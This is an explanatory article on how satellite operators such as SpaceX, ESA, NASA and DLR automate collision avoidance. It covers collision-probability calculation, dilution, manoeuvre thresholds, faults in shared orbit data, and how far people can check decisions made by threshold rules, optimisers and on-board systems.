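# Human oversight of automated collision avoidance for satellites

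## How satellites avoid collisions and which steps are automated

Satellite collision avoidance means predicting when two objects in orbit will pass dangerously close to each other and moving one of them beforehand. For most of its history, software has done the calculations and people have decided whether to fire the thrusters. Some operators now let software make that decision too. The largest of them is SpaceX, the American company behind the Starlink internet satellites. In its half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the fleet, SpaceX (2026) gave figures that add up to 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. Human oversight of such a system can mean approving each manoeuvre, watching with the power to stop one, or checking afterwards what the satellites did.

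### Why satellites meet at high speed

The altitude of a circular orbit determines a satellite's speed. At 550 km, a satellite travels at about 7.6 km per second and circles the Earth in about 95 minutes. Two satellites that follow each other along the same orbit hardly move relative to one another. But orbits tilt at different angles to the equator, so their paths cross. Two objects that each travel at speed *v* and cross at an angle θ approach each other at 2*v* sin(θ/2). At 550 km, this is 10.7 km per second for a right-angled crossing and about 15 km per second for a head-on meeting.

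An encounter at such a speed is over almost at once. In *CAMmary*, a review of methods for designing avoidance manoeuvres, Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues (2025) calculate its duration as 2σ divided by the relative speed, where σ is the typical error in the predicted relative position. With an error of 100 m and a right-angled crossing, the encounter lasts about a fiftieth of a second. That is too short to react on sight, so the operator has to act hours or days ahead, based on a prediction.

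A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects, and the time of closest approach is the moment when they should be nearest to each other. In 2009 the communications satellite Iridium 33 hit the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251. According to Pavanello and colleagues, that collision exposed how poorly operators assessed conjunctions and communicated about them, and started the coordination that exists today.

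Sensors on the ground track the larger objects. Surveillance networks regularly track about 47,360 objects, and about 15,800 satellites still work, according to the European Space Agency's running count (ESA, 2026). Eighteen months earlier, ESA's *Space Environment Statistics* (2025) gave 41,670 and 11,600, so the number of working satellites grew by more than a third while the number of tracked objects grew by about 14%. Counts differ somewhat between agencies. *Collision avoidance*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), put active satellites at more than 18,000 as early as April 2026, with over 12,000 of them in low Earth orbit.

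The catalogues mostly cover only objects larger than about 10 cm. An object of 1 cm can do catastrophic damage (ESA, 2025), and ESA's model estimates that about 1.5 million objects between 1 and 10 cm are in orbit. Operators cannot steer a satellite away from an object that nobody tracks, so everything below concerns only the small part of the danger that comes from tracked objects.

### The data behind a decision

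An ephemeris is a table of a satellite's predicted positions over time, including any manoeuvres its operator has planned. Radar can show where a satellite is and where it will coast, but other operators need the ephemeris to know when its operator plans to fire a thruster. SpaceX publishes ephemerides for its Starlink satellites every hour, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026).

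A covariance describes how uncertain a predicted position and velocity are. It is a 6 × 6 table, covering three components of position and three of velocity, that gives the likely size of each error and how the errors are related. The uncertainty in position can be pictured as a cloud around the predicted position, usually stretched along the direction of flight because a small error in speed makes the satellite arrive increasingly early or late with each orbit. Schaus, Weber and colleagues report in *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC* that an error of 3.15 cm per second in a burn makes a satellite drift about 8 km a day from its planned path.

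The standard warning is the conjunction data message (CDM). Each CDM describes one conjunction and gives the time of closest approach, the predicted separation, both objects' positions and velocities at that moment with their covariances, and some information on the quality of the underlying orbit determination. Pavanello and colleagues stress that a CDM is a proximity alert, and that an operator still has to work out whether a collision is likely. Operators usually do this by computing the collision probability, the estimated chance that the two objects will touch, from the miss distance, the covariances and the sizes of the objects.

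The US squadron that issues most of these messages generated about 600,000 a day in 2023, three times the 2020 rate, according to DLR. ESA's *Automating collision avoidance* (2019) reported hundreds of alerts a week for a typical satellite in low orbit. For most alerts, the estimated risk falls as new tracking data arrive, but about two per satellite per week needed an analyst.

### From warning to burn

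Collision avoidance begins with screening. Every 24 hours, the US Space Force predicts the orbits of all catalogued objects and compares each with every other. Its 19th Space Defense Squadron also screens the ephemerides that operators upload to Space-Track.org, every eight hours according to SpaceX. Computers carry out every stage of this screening, and the operator then receives a conjunction data message (CDM). An automated fleet depends on these outside warnings as much as a manually run one. In the six months to May 2026, SpaceX recorded 22 events in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them, the predictions for the other object were too late or too poor, and in the other three, a Space-Track.org outage delayed the CDM.

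The satellite's operator, or a service working for it, assesses the collision risk. At ESA, a new CDM or ephemeris automatically triggers the calculation. The software computes the collision probability twice, once with the CDM's data for both objects and once with ESA's own orbit data for its satellite, which is usually better. DLR's control centre also combines its own latest orbit data for its satellite with the CDM's data on the other object. Analysts then review any case that exceeds the alert level, and ESA wrote in 2019 that a single case took hours.

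The next step is the go/no-go decision on whether to carry out an avoidance manoeuvre. DLR describes most of the chain as automated, including screening, risk calculation and manoeuvre optimisation, but says many organisations still leave this decision to analysts on call around the clock. Ravi, Frueh and colleagues asked five organisations, including ESA, DLR and the Korean Aerospace Research Institute, how they work for *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*. Each had between two and seven analysts, and three of the five kept somebody on call at all hours. The last CDM they considered before deciding came between 12 and 48 hours before closest approach.

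A person stays involved in the decision because wrongly choosing not to manoeuvre can lose the satellite, while manoeuvring too often uses up fuel and interrupts the mission. Analysts also value human judgement when the data look odd, such as when the collision probability jumps from one message to the next or stays close to the manoeuvre threshold (the probability above which policy is to move), or when they doubt the covariance. Even so, four of the five organisations wanted automation as soon as possible, and the fifth thought it would be valuable later. Three considered the decision deterministic enough to automate. The other two saw software as a possible filter or second opinion, and some analysts expected human supervision to be necessary for the foreseeable future because a mistake could be so severe.

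Software does most of the manoeuvre design. ESA's typical manoeuvres change a satellite's speed by about 1 cm per second. By the proportion given above, that moves the satellite some 2.5 km along its orbit within a day, so a burn made early can be much smaller than one made late. ESA's program can plot how the collision probability changes with the size of a burn half an orbit before the encounter, or search for the smallest burn that brings the risk under a set limit. A burn that avoids one object can raise the risk from another, and ESA's analysts have sometimes had to redesign a manoeuvre by hand until no conjunction remained above the threshold. ESA wants to replace this manual work with an optimisation against several conjunctions at once.

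If the other object is a working satellite, its operator may be planning a manoeuvre too, and two uncoordinated manoeuvres can cancel each other out. The operators therefore have to coordinate before the burn, and sometimes before the go/no-go decision. The analysts Ravi and colleagues surveyed named this coordination as a constraint on automation, because operators generally do not automate it yet. SpaceX reports that it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in its latest half-year.

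*Shifting Satellite Control Paradigms* (Poole, Bettinger and Reith, 2021) describes the traditional routine for sending commands to a satellite. One member of the operations team writes the command script, several others review it, and a satellite operator sends it at the next scheduled contact with a ground station. The review catches mistakes but takes time, and a missed contact delays the commands further. All operators have long left the burn itself to the on-board computer, which fires the thruster at the set time without anyone steering from the ground. The satellite's fault protection can also cancel a burn at short notice, so when ESA lowered the orbit of its retired satellite Sentinel-1B, its analysts screened every planned set of burns twice, once as if it would happen and once as if it would not.

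After a burn, somebody has to check what it actually did, because thrusters push a little too hard or too weakly. ESA normally assumes a typical error of 1.5%. In the Sentinel-1B campaign, the team submitted its ephemerides on Sunday and took the go/no-go decision on Monday morning. The satellite burned between Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday afternoon the team had the first ephemeris calibrated to the burn's actual performance. Conjunctions that no earlier screening had found could appear at that point. Schaus and colleagues call this effect negligible in routine operations, since the Sentinel-1B burns came to 210 cm per second per batch, far more than any ordinary avoidance manoeuvre. In every case, the next screening starts from fresh tracking data. DLR also counts the satellite's return to its working orbit as part of the operation.

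### Degrees of human involvement

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, as in ESA's go/no-go decision on that Monday morning. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can stop it. In autonomous mode, the system decides on manoeuvres and executes them without case-by-case approval; satellites in this mode are informally called "self-driving" or said to be on "autodrive". A fleet in autonomous mode may or may not have a person on the loop. A person on the loop can do little unless they receive the plan early enough to read it and can still cancel it.

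Poole and colleagues make a related distinction between automation, in which a system carries out repetitive tasks, and autonomy, in which the satellite can make changes with little or no human action. By that standard, software that calculates a thousand collision probabilities a day and passes them to an analyst is automated but not autonomous.

Pavanello and colleagues distinguish between ground-based and on-board autonomous systems. In a ground-based system, a computer on Earth reads the CDM, assesses the risk, decides whether to manoeuvre, designs the manoeuvre and uploads the command when the satellite passes over a ground station. In an on-board system, the ground station sends the CDM to the satellite, which does the rest. Ground computers are far more powerful, but an on-board system can make late adjustments without waiting for contact with a ground station. In 2025, Pavanello and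 colleagues thought that ground-based systems were still the better choice, and that only the design of the manoeuvre, not the decision whether to make it, could realistically move on board. However, SpaceX writes of Starlink's "onboard collision avoidance system", and its account of CDMs that arrived too late for a satellite to act fits an on-board system better.

Either arrangement allows human approval, at least in principle. A satellite could plan a manoeuvre on board and wait for consent, and a ground computer can send commands that no person has seen. The location still affects how a person can check a decision. A ground system has the inputs and the finished plan before it sends any commands. For an on-board decision, the operator has to arrange for the satellite to send that information down in time for someone to check it.

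### What "AI" refers to

Press reports tend to call all of these systems "AI", but they use two quite different kinds of software. The first kind applies a fixed rule. Ravi and colleagues cite SpaceX as an operator that automates the go/no-go decision with thresholds on collision probability, so a satellite moves only if the probability is above the threshold. A person with the same data can repeat the calculation.

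The other kind is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Ravi and colleagues also built one of these, a long short-term memory network (a neural network for sequences, here the series of CDMs about one conjunction). They trained it on 6,400 simulated conjunctions and tested it on 1,600 more. Its F1-score, which combines the share of its "go" decisions that were right with the share of collisions it caught, was 88%. This result is promising, but half of the simulated conjunctions ended in collisions, and hardly any real ones do. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often such a model would order needless manoeuvres in service.

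ESA announced in 2019 that it was preparing to use machine learning to assess risks, improve the decision and perhaps one day send the orders. Pavanello and colleagues consider machine learning a generally accepted option for automating the decision, but prefer classical optimisation for designing the manoeuvre. A single system may well use both, so calling it "AI-controlled" leaves unclear whether a choice came from machine learning or classical optimisation.

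### How many manoeuvres there are

SpaceX's reports to the FCC are the best public record of automated avoidance at scale, partly because few other operators publish anything comparable. The figures for the earlier periods come from two accounts of those reports, Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and space journalist Peter B. de Selding's *SpaceX*.

| Half-year | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres | Source |
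|---|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 | Advanced Television |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 | Advanced Television |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 | de Selding |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 | SpaceX |

The latest total includes 65,137 manoeuvres by the older Gen 1 satellites and 142,015 by the newer Gen 2 satellites. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reported "over 355,000" manoeuvres in a year, which is the sum of the last two rows.

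The table is a poor measure of how crowded space has become, partly because the fleet grew from more than 9,000 satellites at the time of de Selding's report to more than 11,000 by October 2026. SpaceX also lowered its threshold, so its satellites now move for conjunctions that would not have triggered a maneuver before. When the count nearly tripled in early 2025, de Selding noted in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that the lower threshold made it hard to conclude anything about the orbital environment.

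Rates per satellite remove the effect of fleet size. Pavanello and colleagues cite about 12 manoeuvres per satellite per year under an earlier threshold of 1 in 100,000. SpaceX reports about 36 for Gen 1 and 46 for Gen 2 under its present threshold of 3 in 10 million. The stricter threshold and heavier traffic must together account for the increase, but the published totals are not enough to separate their effects.

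Traffic plays some part in how often satellites manoeuvre. According to SpaceX, the ten objects that its satellites avoided most often were all satellites rather than debris. Together they caused 13,541 manoeuvres, about 6.5% of the total, and a single Chinese satellite caused 1,809, or ten a day. By contrast, ESA's satellites averaged a little more than one manoeuvre each in 2019, the vast majority to avoid debris.

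Starlink's latest total averages about 1,140 manoeuvres a day. Spending one hour on each would take analysts more than 140 eight-hour shifts every day, not counting alerts that led to no manoeuvre. Waiting for approval could also keep a satellite from moving when it should. But a badly set threshold or a misread covariance would affect manoeuvres across the whole fleet, and other operators have to plan around burns that no person individually decided on. What must a person be able to check, and must they be able to check it as the warning develops, in the hours before the burn, or only afterwards from the record?

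## Judging a collision warning

The decision to move a satellite usually depends on one number, the collision probability, so anyone checking the decision has to start with how that number was produced. NASA's current *Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook* (2026) recommends it as the main measure of collision likelihood. The calculation is short, and two analysts with the same inputs will nearly always get the same answer, but they often have different inputs.

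### Computing the probability

The usual method comes from the Space Shuttle programme. NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024), a technical appendix to the handbook, describes it, starting from the two positions and covariances in the conjunction data message (CDM). Only the relative position matters for a collision, so the analyst subtracts one position from the other and adds the two covariances. The combined uncertainty is by convention centred on the other object. The analyst also draws a sphere around each object and adds the two radii to get the combined radius, *R*. The objects count as colliding if their centres come within *R* of each other.

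The next step reduces the problem from three dimensions to two. During the fraction of a second that the encounter lasts, the satellite moves past the other object in practically a straight line and sweeps out a tube of radius *R*. An error along the direction of relative motion changes when the satellite passes, but not how closely, so the analyst can ignore it. That leaves the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity. In this plane the tube appears as a disc of radius *R*, whose centre lies one miss distance *d* from the middle of the cloud. The collision probability is the share of the cloud that falls inside the disc:

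P = 1/(2π√det *C*) · ∬ exp(−½ *r*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*r*) d*x* d*y*

Here *C* is the 2 × 2 covariance in the plane, *r* = (*x*, *y*) is a point's position measured from the middle of the cloud, and the integral runs over the disc.

Suppose the cloud is equally wide in both directions, with a standard deviation *s*, and the disc is small by comparison. The density of the cloud then hardly changes across the disc, so it is enough to multiply the density at the disc's centre, exp(−*d*²/2*s*²)/(2π*s*²), by the disc's area, π*R*²:

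P ≈ (*R*²/2*s*²) · exp(−*d*²/2*s*²)

The table gives an example with a combined size of 10 m and a predicted miss distance of 200 m. It compares the result at three levels of uncertainty with the customary manoeuvre threshold and with SpaceX's.

| Uncertainty *s* | Collision probability | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | about 7 in a million | No | Yes |
| 100 m | about 7 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
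| 1,000 m | about 5 in 100,000 | No | Yes |

The predicted miss is the same in every row. A satellite under the customary rule would move only in the 100 m case, and a Starlink satellite would move in all three. (According to Pavanello and colleagues, this kind of shortcut needs an uncertainty at least ten times *R*. At 50 m it is only five times, and the full integral comes out about 7% higher, which changes neither answer.)

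The probability grows with the square of *R*, so it is sensitive to the size of the objects. In the 100 m case, any *R* below about 3.8 m would bring the probability under 1 in 10,000. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, gives object size as one reason why NASA and the US Department of Defense get different probabilities for the same encounter. NASA uses the real dimensions of its own satellites, while the Department generally uses default sizes of 5 m for any payload, 3 m for a rocket body and 1 m for a piece of debris. The software that calculates the probability in a US message may also take the shortcut of integrating over the square that encloses the disc, which overstates the probability by about 27% for a small disc.

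The method assumes that the two objects meet only once, that their paths are straight and their covariances constant during the encounter, and that their position errors follow a bell curve, with negligible error in velocity. Most fast encounters in low orbit meet these conditions. When satellites drift alongside each other for hours, the assumptions fail and analysts use slower methods, such as drawing many possible positions at random and counting how often the objects touch.

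The method also assumes that the two objects' errors are independent, which is less safe. Both objects fly through the same thin upper atmosphere, so a wrong forecast of its density causes errors in both predicted positions. NASA reports that when analysts corrected for this in 250 conjunctions between objects with noticeable drag, the collision probability hardly changed in slightly more than half. In about a third it fell, in many cases by more than a factor of ten, and in the rest it rose by a factor of 1.5 to 5. For a case near the threshold, a change in either direction could reverse the decision.

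### When poor data lower the probability

The 50 m and 1,000 m cases both give collision probabilities below 1 in 10,000, but for opposite reasons. At 50 m, the predicted miss is four standard deviations, which is good evidence that the objects will miss each other. At 1,000 m, the prediction of where the other object will pass could be off by a kilometre or two, so the cloud is spread so thinly that hardly any of it lies inside the disc. Analysts call this dilution, and it can make a dangerous approach look safe.

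As the uncertainty grows from zero, the collision probability first rises and then falls. In the simplified formula it peaks at *s* = *d*/√2. In the example, the peak is about 9 in 10,000, at *s* = 141 m. Past the peak, worse data give a lower probability. This dilution can go so far that no approach would trigger a manoeuvre. Once *s* exceeds 707 m, two objects with a combined size of 10 m have a collision probability below 1 in 10,000 even if the prediction is a direct hit.

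An operator cannot fix this by knowing its own satellite's position more precisely. The covariances add, so the larger error dominates. For example, errors of 10 m for the satellite and 1,000 m for a piece of debris combine to about 1,000 m. *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft* (Newman, 2026) shows a real conjunction of this sort, in which the satellite's error ellipses are small but the debris's three-standard-deviation ellipse extends past the edge of the figure.

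There is some dispute over whether a diluted probability is wrong. If the covariance is realistic, about five of every 100,000 approaches like the 1,000 m case would end in a collision. An operator who accepts that rate for well-tracked objects could reasonably accept it here too. But the operator cannot tell those five from the others, and with a fixed threshold the worst-tracked objects can cause the fewest alarms. More tracking helps because it shrinks the cloud and gives a new estimate of the miss distance. The new estimate is usually comfortably large, but sometimes the probability jumps instead, perhaps with only hours left to act.

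If no further tracking arrives in time, the operator can replace the calculated probability with the highest one that any plausible covariance would give. Satcat's *Risk Metrics*, the documentation of a commercial tool for satellite operators, describes using such a maximum when one object's covariance is missing or the case is diluted. Using it for every warning would be impractical, because with a combined size of 10 m, the maximum exceeds 1 in 10,000 for every predicted miss under about 600 m and SpaceX's threshold for every miss under about 11 km. Hejduk and Snow (2018), in *CA Risk Assessment Approaches*, list several other remedies, including a method from the French space agency that rescales the covariance and one based on whether the two objects' error ellipsoids overlap. NASA considers the alternatives generally more conservative than the plain probability. It lets operators use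 them but does not recommend them as the standard.

### Choosing a threshold

NASA recommends acting when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, and reports that operators broadly agree on this threshold. It defends the threshold from experience, saying that operators have been able to sustain the balance it strikes between safety and disruption. According to Oktenli's essay *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (2026), several teams at ESA typically start preparing a manoeuvre when the probability crosses this threshold.

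The right threshold depends on how much risk an operator will accept and how many manoeuvres it can carry out. NASA suggests 1 in 100,000 for missions that want to be more careful. An operator with more conjunctions than it can avoid might tolerate ten times the usual risk if a collision would create little debris, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces. NASA also advises moving whenever the predicted miss is smaller than *R*, though it expects this rule to matter only rarely, because such a close approach normally has a high collision probability. In a diluted case, however, even a predicted direct hit can stay below the threshold.

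SpaceX moves a satellite when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times stricter than the customary one. It also uses criteria based on miss distance, but does not say what the distances are. An outsider who recalculates the probability from a CDM therefore cannot always tell whether a Starlink satellite should have moved.

SpaceX has good reason to use such a strict threshold, because small risks add up across a large fleet. NASA's analysts look after about 100 satellites, while SpaceX's manoeuvre totals and rates imply an average of about 9,800 in the half-year to May 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that the 207,152 conjunctions that prompted Starlink's latest half-year of manoeuvres had an average collision probability of 1 in a million. At least 99% of them would then have been below 1 in 10,000, but if SpaceX had ignored them all, it could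 have expected about 0.2 collisions in six months, or one every two and a half years.

A strict threshold also makes dilution less of a problem. In the example with a 200 m miss, the customary rule triggers a manoeuvre when the uncertainty is between about 65 m and 690 m, while SpaceX's rule triggers one between about 42 m and 13 km. NASA says a more conservative threshold may allow an operator to simplify other parts of its risk assessment. This is probably much of the attraction for an automated fleet, since the operator needs fewer analysts if its satellites move whenever the data are doubtful.

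But with either the customary threshold or SpaceX's, nearly all manoeuvres are responses to false alarms, and the satellite would have been safe if it had stayed put. If the probabilities are accurate, manoeuvres made right at the customary threshold prevent one collision per 10,000 manoeuvres. At SpaceX's threshold, they prevent one per 3.3 million or so.

SpaceX describes the burden of its manoeuvres as considerable, and fuel may well be the smaller part of it. A Gen 2 satellite makes 46 burns a year. If each changed its speed by 1 cm per second, as ESA's typical burns do, the total would be about half a metre per second, less than a quarter of one batch of burns in the Sentinel-1B campaign. Oktenli also counts interrupted payload operations, changes to the satellite's later conjunctions, and the chance of surprising another operator. After a manoeuvre, any forecast that used the old path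 is out of date until the operator has calculated and shared the new one. Other operators bear some of this burden, although they had no say in the threshold.

Waiting is another way to reduce false alarms, since new tracking data often make a manoeuvre unnecessary, but a late burn has to be larger and more disruptive. NASA knows of no clear rule for how long to wait and says the choice often depends on practical matters, such as who will be on shift. The decision can wait until what NASA calls the manoeuvre commitment point, after which there is too little time to move the satellite out of the way. The threshold should apply to the collision probability at that point, and a high value three days earlier is mostly a reason to get better data.

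### Faults in the shared data

The best prediction of a working satellite's path should come from its own operator. NASA asks operators of satellites in low orbit to publish ephemerides covering the next seven days and to update them at least daily, or three times a day for satellites that come below 500 km. Each ephemeris should include every known manoeuvre and a realistic covariance at every point. SpaceX's July 2026 report to the FCC describes how far practice falls short of this.

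Many operators provide no ephemeris or covariance. Others stop uploading for long periods, or share ephemerides only before a planned manoeuvre or after radar-based screening has found a high risk. Some files arrive too late to screen. In each case, the warning may not account for a planned burn. SpaceX singles out Chinese and Russian operators for often sharing neither ephemerides nor contact details. Every launch is also followed by a gap of a day to several weeks between the end of the required launch screening and the time the US squadron has catalogued the new satellites and begun to screen them.

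The files that do arrive can be wrong. SpaceX has received trajectories that are physically implausible, such as suborbital or highly elongated paths for satellites in stable circular orbits. Software can easily catch these by comparing the file with the satellite's last tracked orbit. An ephemeris that is off by a few hundred metres in the same direction every time is harder to notice. SpaceX attributes many such errors to unreliable thrusters and badly planned manoeuvres.

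Overconfident covariances are even harder to notice, because each file looks normal. If the true uncertainty in the example is 100 m but the covariance gives 50 m, the calculated probability falls from 7 in 10,000 to 7 in a million. If it gives 40 m, the probability is about 1 in 10 million, and even SpaceX's threshold would not trigger a manoeuvre. A strict threshold therefore protects much less well against falsely precise data than against data whose covariance shows they are poor. A rule based on miss distance does not use the covariance, so it would still catch a case like this if the distance were set wide enough.

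SpaceX is not a neutral source, since it competes with some of these operators and wants the FCC to impose its reporting duties on them too. Its list of faults gives no rates and doesn't name the operators behind the poor-quality files. Still, SpaceX attributes most of its own failures to reduce risk to late or poor predictions for the other object. The problem dates back to at least 2021, when OneWeb, another internet-satellite operator, underestimated the uncertainty in its predictions.

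### What to ask of a warning

Two warnings with the same collision probability can deserve different responses. Oktenli proposes that every alert include the age of the data, the source of the covariance and the main assumptions. Until then, the person reviewing a warning has to look for this information in the system that produced the warning.

The first thing to check is the age of the data, meaning when a sensor last observed each object and how far beyond that observation the prediction reaches. Analysts fit an orbit to tracking data from a certain span of days. Under most conditions, NASA considers an object insufficiently tracked if the time from the last fit to the closest approach is longer than that span. A manoeuvre based on such data could make matters worse. Even a recent message may not include the latest tracking data. According to Newman, NASA's analysts can issue a new message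 as soon as fresh measurements come in, sometimes several hours before the Department of Defense's regular messages.

The next thing to check is where the covariance came from. When the tracking system cannot calculate a precise orbit, the CDM may contain a default covariance, a placeholder that corresponds to an error of tens of thousands of kilometres. The formula then gives a collision probability of less than one in a trillion. Software that only compared this probability with a threshold would treat the conjunction as perfectly safe, when the danger is unknown. NASA's rule is that operators should not base a manoeuvre on such data.

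*CA Event Actionability* (Hejduk, 2018) describes a check on the orbit behind a calculated covariance. The software takes the differences between the measurements and the fitted orbit, weights them by the expected measurement error, and computes their root mean square. A value near one means the fit is about as good as the sensors allow. A large value points to a poor fit or a wrong estimate of the sensors' errors, and an analyst must review the orbit by hand if the value exceeds a set limit.

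The most direct way to test a covariance is to check how well earlier ones matched the actual errors. An operator can compare old predictions with where the satellite actually went and scale each error by its predicted uncertainty. If the covariances are realistic, the squared scaled errors in the three position components add up to three on average. The 2023 edition of NASA's handbook warns that a correct average is not enough, and recommends a statistical test of the whole distribution of errors. Anyone who has kept another operator's published ephemerides and has good tracking of its satellites can test that operator's covariances the same way. The test needs many past predictions, so someone has to run it before the warning arrives.

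The reviewer also needs to know whether the other object can manoeuvre. Debris keeps to a predictable path, but a working satellite may have a planned burn that the prediction leaves out. Operators can mark their satellites on Space-Track.org as active and manoeuvrable, and NASA asks them to keep these entries current.

Finally, an operator can check whether independent trackers agree. According to Newman, the Department of Defense updates most orbits automatically, without human review, while NASA's analysts redo the orbits by hand for objects that come close to NASA's satellites. The results can differ notably, and she prefers NASA's version for NASA's own satellites. NASA can give them that much attention because it has only about 100. An operator with thousands of satellites has to rely on the automatic version far more often.

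The 2023 handbook advises against relying on the majority view when sources disagree. With only two or three providers there is no meaningful majority, and the outlier may be the only one to have noticed that a satellite manoeuvred. In US Space Force exercises, a single company's solution has repeatedly differed from all the others and later turned out to be better. A person who sees a disagreement should check which source has the newest tracking data and whether either object has manoeuvred since the other sources last observed it.

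## What makes the decision, and how far a person can inspect it

An operator that trusts the data behind a warning must still decide whether and how to move the satellite. Operators and researchers use or test four kinds of software for this: fixed thresholds, optimisers, models trained on past warnings, and controllers trained by trial and error in a simulator. A person with the inputs can repeat a threshold decision by hand, but even the owner of a trained model may be able to reproduce its answer without learning why the model gave it.

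### Starlink's threshold rule

Most public information about Starlink's decision system comes from letters, talks and web pages SpaceX has produced since 2019. The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night* reports that David Goldstein of SpaceX told a conference that year that the satellites could manoeuvre by themselves, using uploaded data and their own position data. In August 2021, SpaceX told the FCC that the data on other objects came from the US military's tracking squadron, in a presentation quoted at length in Tesmanian's *SpaceX Discusses Starlink Orbital Space Safety Plan With The Federal Communications Commission*.

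Goldman (2021), SpaceX's director of satellite policy, told the FCC in a letter that a Starlink satellite moved if the collision probability exceeded 1 in 100,000. It fired its thruster about 12 hours before closest approach, usually once and along its direction of flight. SpaceX has since lowered the threshold and added miss-distance criteria that it has not published. The 12-hour figure may also be out of date, because in late 2025 a Starlink satellite reacted to a warning much closer to the time of closest approach.

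The avoidance system mostly deals with debris and other companies' satellites. SpaceX assigns each Starlink satellite a slot in an orbit designed so that satellites in their slots cannot collide with each other, and it uses active avoidance within the fleet only as a backup.

The system produces a burn and a new ephemeris. According to Starlink's *Satellite Operators*, the ephemeris files on Space-Track.org cover the next 72 hours and include covariances. Another operator can therefore see a planned burn in the file, but not which warning or criterion led to it.

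The amount of human checking has changed, or at least SpaceX's description of it has. In 2019, when the fleet was a few months old, controllers on the ground double-checked the satellites' decisions. By August 2021, the satellites assessed risks and planned manoeuvres "without human input", and people had "an oversight role, as an added measure of safety". Humans were still on the loop, with staff on call around the clock who could veto a manoeuvre. SpaceX described the veto as a way to let another operator move its own satellite instead, with staff commanding the Starlink satellite to stay on its path.

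The latest evidence is a late-2025 case described in *Stargaze*, SpaceX's 2026 account of its new tracking system. Another operator's satellite made an unannounced manoeuvre five hours before closest approach, which cut the predicted miss distance from about 9,000 m to about 60 m. The Starlink satellite reacted within an hour. SpaceX writes that the response might have failed if it had required human approval, so it evidently required none. SpaceX does not say whether a controller looked at the plan anyway. At more than 1,100 manoeuvres a day, it seems unlikely that anyone checks each one, and people more likely look at samples or alarms.

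SpaceX has also not explained how the system treats bad data. In April 2021, a Starlink satellite and a OneWeb satellite had a conjunction with a collision probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, above the published threshold for a manoeuvre at the time. SpaceX gave less weight to the warnings based on OneWeb's own predictions, whose uncertainties OneWeb admitted were too small, and recommended waiting for another message. That was sensible, but a person who knew only the threshold would have predicted a manoeuvre. Goldman's letter does not make clear whether staff or software discounted the warnings, or what rule they followed. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) lists similar questions about two encounters in 2021, including why one of the Starlink satellites had not moved.

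*Stargaze* improves the data but makes checking harder. It uses nearly 30,000 star trackers, the cameras with which satellites determine their orientation, to detect passing objects about 30 million times a day. SpaceX calculates orbits from these detections and issues its own CDMs. One company can now supply the tracking, the warning and the decision, so verifying them requires outside evidence. SpaceX offers the warnings free to operators that share their own ephemerides, and Starlink's documentation promises screening results typically in less than a minute. These operators can see the warnings that concern them, but they still need tracking from another source to test whether the warnings are right.

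### Optimisers and ESA's CREAM project

A threshold says when to move. An optimiser works out the burn, and its inputs are the predicted encounter, the covariances and the limits of the satellite. For a short burn, the calculation fits in a few lines. A change in velocity Δ*v* shifts the satellite in the encounter plane by *M*Δ*v*, where the matrix *M* comes from orbital mechanics and depends on how early the burn takes place. If *d* is the predicted miss as a vector and *C* the combined covariance, the new separation in units of uncertainty is *D*, where

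*D*² = (*d* + *M*Δ*v*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*d* + *M*Δ*v*)

For small objects, the collision probability is then about *R*²/(2√det *C*) · exp(−*D*²/2). The optimiser searches for the smallest Δ*v* that makes *D* large enough.

In the earlier example, the miss is 200 m, the uncertainty is 100 m and the combined size is 10 m, so *D* is 2 and the probability is about 7 in 10,000. Lowering the probability to 1 in a million requires a *D* of about 4.1, or a miss of about 413 m. If the orbits cross at a right angle and the shift adds directly to the miss, the satellite must be about 300 m ahead of or behind its original predicted position. A burn a day earlier that changes its speed by just over 1 mm per second is enough.

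Anyone with the same inputs can check this burn by putting it into the formula and calculating the new collision probability, without knowing how the optimiser found it. Proving that no smaller burn would have worked is harder, but a mistake there only wastes fuel. The search for new conjunctions on the changed path needs more care, because it can only cover objects on the software's list.

ESA is developing such tools in a programme called Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation (CREAM). Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues reported its status in April 2025 in *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy*. GMV, the space-software company that leads several of the projects, had developed a ground system that assesses risks and designs manoeuvres. A second project had implemented late commanding of manoeuvres on a small computer of the kind satellites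 carry. A system to help operators coordinate had been designed and was under development, and a demonstration satellite was in an early phase.

Oliveira and colleagues also proposed an on-board system that builds on this work, and compared four ways of dividing the job between the ground and the satellite. In the traditional arrangement, the ground does everything. In the second, the ground uploads a finished manoeuvre and the satellite uses its latest position data to decide whether to carry it out. In the third, the satellite receives several manoeuvres and can combine them. In the fourth, it assesses the risk and designs the manoeuvre entirely on board. A person can inspect a single uploaded manoeuvre in advance, but if the satellite combines several, they can inspect only the uploaded manoeuvres and not the resulting burn.

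They left out the arrangement that seems most natural for human oversight, in which the satellite plans a manoeuvre and the ground approves or overrides it. Earlier CREAM work had found that a ground check after an on-board step takes nearly as much time and money as doing everything on the ground. That explains why an engineer who has paid for on-board autonomy would not want such a check, though it doesn't show that the check would be useless. The ground is involved again if the planned manoeuvre creates another conjunction before the original one.

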